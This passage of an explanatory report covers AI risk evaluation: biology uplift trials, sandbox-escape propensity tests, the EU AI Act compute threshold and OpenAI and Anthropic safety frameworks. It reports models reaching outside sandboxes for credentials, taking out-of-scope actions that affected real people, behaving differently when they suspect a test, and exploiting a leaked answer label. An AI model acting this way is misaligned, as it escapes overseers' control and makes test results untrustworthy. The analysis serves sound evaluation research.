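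The expert score of 21.1% looks surprisingly low, perhaps partly because a question can have several correct options. Suppose a question lists five statements and gives credit only if the test-taker judges all five correctly. An expert with an independent 73% chance of being right about each statement would get full credit on only about 21% of questions (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). A model that scores above 21.1% has outscored the experts, but they may know much more than 21.1% of the material. The Beam report also cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

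To find out whether such knowledge helps anyone, researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Until recently, hands-on studies of uplift were rare, and most had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the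 results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), and five without (6.6%).

This result leaves open whether AI helped. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Some weaker evidence suggests that AI helped. On the easiest of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis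 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

A modest improvement on one task can have little effect on how many people complete all of them. The success rate for growing cells was 55%. If the other two core tasks had success rates of 30% and 40%, and the three were independent, 6.6% of people would complete everything (0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40). If AI raised the first rate to 69% without changing the other two, overall completion would rise only to 8.3%. A novice needs help at the hardest step, and in this trial the models were poor at it. On the task with the most technical design work, they often recommended the wrong materials, and participants had trouble getting accurate answers from them.

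A written test also leaves out much of what the work involves. The test supplies the questions, whereas a novice doing the work has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. Some of the skills are also manual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to feel that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

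Researchers can also test uplift on computers, which is cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied two groups of novices. Ten people without a scientific background took written and multiple-choice tests, including the virology one, and 47 with scientific training did programming tasks. This design shows whether novices can get expert answers out of a model, but not whether they could act on them in a laboratory.

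The models in the laboratory trial are now a year and a half old, and results with today's models could be very different. In METR's trials, AI tools slowed programmers down in early 2025 but appeared to speed them up within a year. The laboratory trial also studied novices working alone. A trained biologist who can already handle the equipment may gain more from a model's knowledge, or may gain little because they already have most of that knowledge. The trial does show that models could beat experts on written tests of laboratory skill while giving beginners at most modest help with actual laboratory work.

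### Measuring what a model tends to do

Uplift matters when a person wants to use a model to do harm. If the worry is that the model will do something nobody asked for, testers need to measure its propensity to do so, which ability tests can't measure.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. Companies often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside it. The model does not need to escape and is not told to, so the test shows whether it will anyway.

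In Anthropic's tests in weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). The newer model was also better at finding software flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). It was more capable at a hazardous task but less likely to misuse that ability, so someone who looked only at the hacking scores would have thought it the more dangerous of the two.

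The meaning of such a percentage depends on what the testers count. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but that the rate at which they go on to behave in misaligned ways has fallen sharply. The 3.1% is presumably closer to the rate of misaligned behavior, so the higher figures are a better estimate of how often the model will leave its sandbox when tempted.

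Propensity also varies with the situation, far more than ability does. The scenarios in Siren are meant to be tempting, so the rates in everyday work should be lower. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report a weakness, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The tendency is therefore partly a result of the set-up.

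Outside observers have also seen Mythos 5 exceed the limits of a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in this set-up could be from about 11% to 35%. The exercise was designed to test ability rather than propensity, and its score would not have included the most worrying result.

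### When models suspect a test

AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, and sometimes write this in their reasoning. If a model behaves better when this happens, its results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. According to the Help Net Security article, Mythos 5.2 mentioned possible testing more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

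Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and misuses what it finds in 1% of those, but does so in 22% of the scenarios that it takes to be real. The overall rate would be:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.031

That is 3.1%, the same as the result for Mythos 5.2. A model that misbehaved 3.1% of the time regardless of what it believed would get the same score but be about seven times safer in real use. Testers can look for the difference by comparing runs where a model expresses suspicion with runs where it doesn't, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

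Suspicion that it is being tested could also raise a model's rate of bad behaviour. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may see no harm in breaking a rule, since no real person would be hurt. In the cybersecurity incidents with Claude models, for example, the instructions had described a simulation. A high rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore overstate how badly the model would behave if it knew the stakes were real, just as a low rate may understate it.

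## How do companies and laws turn test scores into risk decisions?

Companies and regulators have to decide how to treat a model before anyone knows how it will behave in use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, by putting extra duties on the makers of those with "systemic risk". The makers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still sell them.

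### The EU's compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

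By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

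Compute is a limited measure because it reflects the work that went into a model, not what the model can do. A developer with better methods could make a more capable model with less compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the types of input and output. Because the criteria also include benchmarks and capability evaluations, a small but very capable model can still qualify.

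A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification, but has to supply the evidence. Two legal summaries of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe what the provider must show in different terms. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that it has to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that it has to demonstrate, from the model's capabilities, that the model doesn't present a systemic risk. The difference affects how much test scores can help the provider. If poor training data had left a large model mediocre, low scores on many benchmarks could show that it was well behind the leading models. Showing that it poses no systemic risk would be much harder, because low scores are weak evidence of safety.

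### Measuring "high-impact capabilities"

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, like an IQ score, so a model's status depends partly on what other models can do. A model could fall behind the most advanced ones and remain just as dangerous.

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre announced the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, to inform its work on the Act. One study in the collection, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests choosing a diverse set of existing benchmarks and combining the scores with principal component analysis. Ren and colleagues used the same technique to calculate their capabilities score. The study does not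 necessarily represent the Commission's position.

Under *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that a combined score predicts generality and capabilities well. It is a less convincing predictor of risk, partly because it can't reflect differences in safeguards or access.

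A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual-trigger" system that combines capability measures with safety benchmarks. It acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still in development. They would also need to be chosen carefully, because one that mostly tracks general ability would just measure capability again.

### OpenAI's threshold for biological risk

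Leading companies have their own rules, which rely more on tests of specific dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold unless it has sufficient safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

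OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for this level, each with an "indicative threshold". For three of them, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tests hands-on knowledge, it is the score a group of experts would get by giving the group's most common answer to each question.

| What the test covers | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
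|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the percentages imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. Astra is well below the cut-off if those 16 count as wrong, but above it if they count as right.

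Astra passed three of the four cut-offs by the cautious method, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI added that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change this conclusion, a reasonable caveat given how little AI helped novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. The company's Safety Advisory Group advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Astra's biology safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated monitors that block dangerous answers, and a separate access programme for approved life-science organisations.

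OpenAI also uses low scores to rule out the next level, "Critical", at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra fell short of the cut-off on all four current tests for this level. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, below the cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI set that cut-off after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing one was difficult.

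A low score can be very misleading, as a test that OpenAI has just retired shows. OpenAI had once treated a score of 30% on this test as the sign of a dangerous ability. Each problem listed five proteins designed to bind to a target, exactly one of which worked. Random guessing would score about 20%, but Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The models weren't told how many of the five worked, so their scores may partly reflect how they handled that uncertainty. Some early versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

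### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has retired two tests that it used to assess the High level, because models now do too well on them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but that score was also inconclusive. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination.

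OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company next built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas. According to the system card, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but Astra broke into the official release after 12 more hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

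OpenAI sets no cutoff score for its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra succeeded against two such systems in OpenAI's laboratory, but Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. Whether these results amount to "many" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical.

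OpenAI had acted before it reached that conclusion. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, and two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards, including closer monitoring and limits on who could use the model for advanced security work. A Critical rating describes what the model can do, so it didn't prevent a release once OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

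### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had similar trouble with the danger that AI will automate AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways for a model to cross the threshold for this danger. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

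In its example, the policy measures "twice as fast" in effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. If each contributes a threefold gain in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and two years of such progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model wouldn't cross the threshold by this second route if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined enough to leave the overall pace the same.

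The definition doesn't include a test or a score. Instead, Anthropic's staff gather evidence in a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Planned safeguards at this level include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, carrying out ambitious security projects, and systematically checking the models' alignment. If Anthropic leaves important information out of the public report, at least one outside reviewer must assess the full version.

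Anthropic's policy used to rely more on fixed rules. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In 2026 it gave up the unconditional commitment to pause, arguing that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

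In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". As models grew stronger, its assessments had become more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work, even though this was required only if the model crossed the threshold. By August, the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated as well.

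### What the International AI Safety Report found

Even if a test is hard enough, a model may behave differently once people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by the UK government and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It calls this an "evaluation gap". It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

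heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of the unevenness that the experts described. Systems that did well in complex settings could fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. The examples themselves may be out of date, but uneven abilities make it risky to generalise from any test to a task it doesn't include.

The experts still recommend testing as one of several layers. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists threat modelling (working out how a system could contribute to harm), capability evaluations and incident reports. Incident reports help with the evaluation gap because they come from actual use, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

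### A trigger, a proof of safety or a proof of danger?

The same score can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Suppose there are 100 models, and ten of them could help someone cause a disaster. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 1 | 63 | 1.6% |

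The test is poor proof of danger because three-quarters of the models it flags are harmless. It looks better as proof of safety, since only one of the 64 unflagged models is dangerous, but that rate may still be far too high if the harm is a pandemic. The test works well as a trigger for closer study. Evaluators would examine 36 models instead of 100 and would find nine of the ten dangerous ones, if that study was reliable.

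Using a score as a trigger also assumes the least about what the test measures. The test only has to be related to the danger, and a false alarm creates some extra work. The evidence on validity mostly supports this use. A high score on a written virology test is a good reason to run a laboratory trial or to add safeguards while waiting for the results, even though the test can't show that the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

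Showing that a model is safe or dangerous takes more than a test score. A low score supports a claim of safety only through an argument that the model is unable to cause harm. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on this kind of argument, which weakens as models improve. A high score can come close to proving that a model has a dangerous ability when the test requires the dangerous act itself, as when Astra broke into a real browser. Even then, the risk depends on who can use the model and what the safeguards stop.

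A trigger stops separating dangerous models from safe ones when the test saturates. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and all 100 score above the cut-off, the test flags all of them, and the company knows no more about which 10 are dangerous than it did before the test. It can then study every model closely or build a harder test. Either is safer than raising the cut-off so that the test flags fewer models, unless there is independent evidence that the old cut-off was too low.

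### Fixed numbers or expert judgement?

The case for numerical thresholds is strongest when a company would prefer not to stop. A developer that has spent heavily on a model can find reasons to call it safe, and employees may find it hard to object. Choosing a number in advance leaves less room for such reasoning. It also lets companies plan, as the compute threshold does, and lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule.

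Developers can evade a numerical threshold by training a model with just under 10²⁵ operations, or by improving its score on a safety test without making it safer. The threshold may also have little to do with the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, an 80th-percentile expert's score is a sensible reference point for a virology test, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that score.

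Experts can notice details that a score doesn't show. OpenAI's staff saw from the records of individual tasks that Astra had recalled an old flaw, and that a label had revealed part of an answer. Experts can also weigh conflicting results, such as those from the browser attack and Irregular's tests. The main objection is that the people who make the final decisions at both companies also run the business. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually judge whether each developer's case is adequate.

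It is probably better to use a numerical threshold to determine when scrutiny begins and who has to produce the evidence, and to have experts interpret that evidence. The EU's rule for contested classifications already works roughly like this. A provider can't dispute whether its model used more than 10²⁵ operations, but it can present evidence about what the model does. The Commission, which didn't build the model, then judges whether that evidence is good enough.
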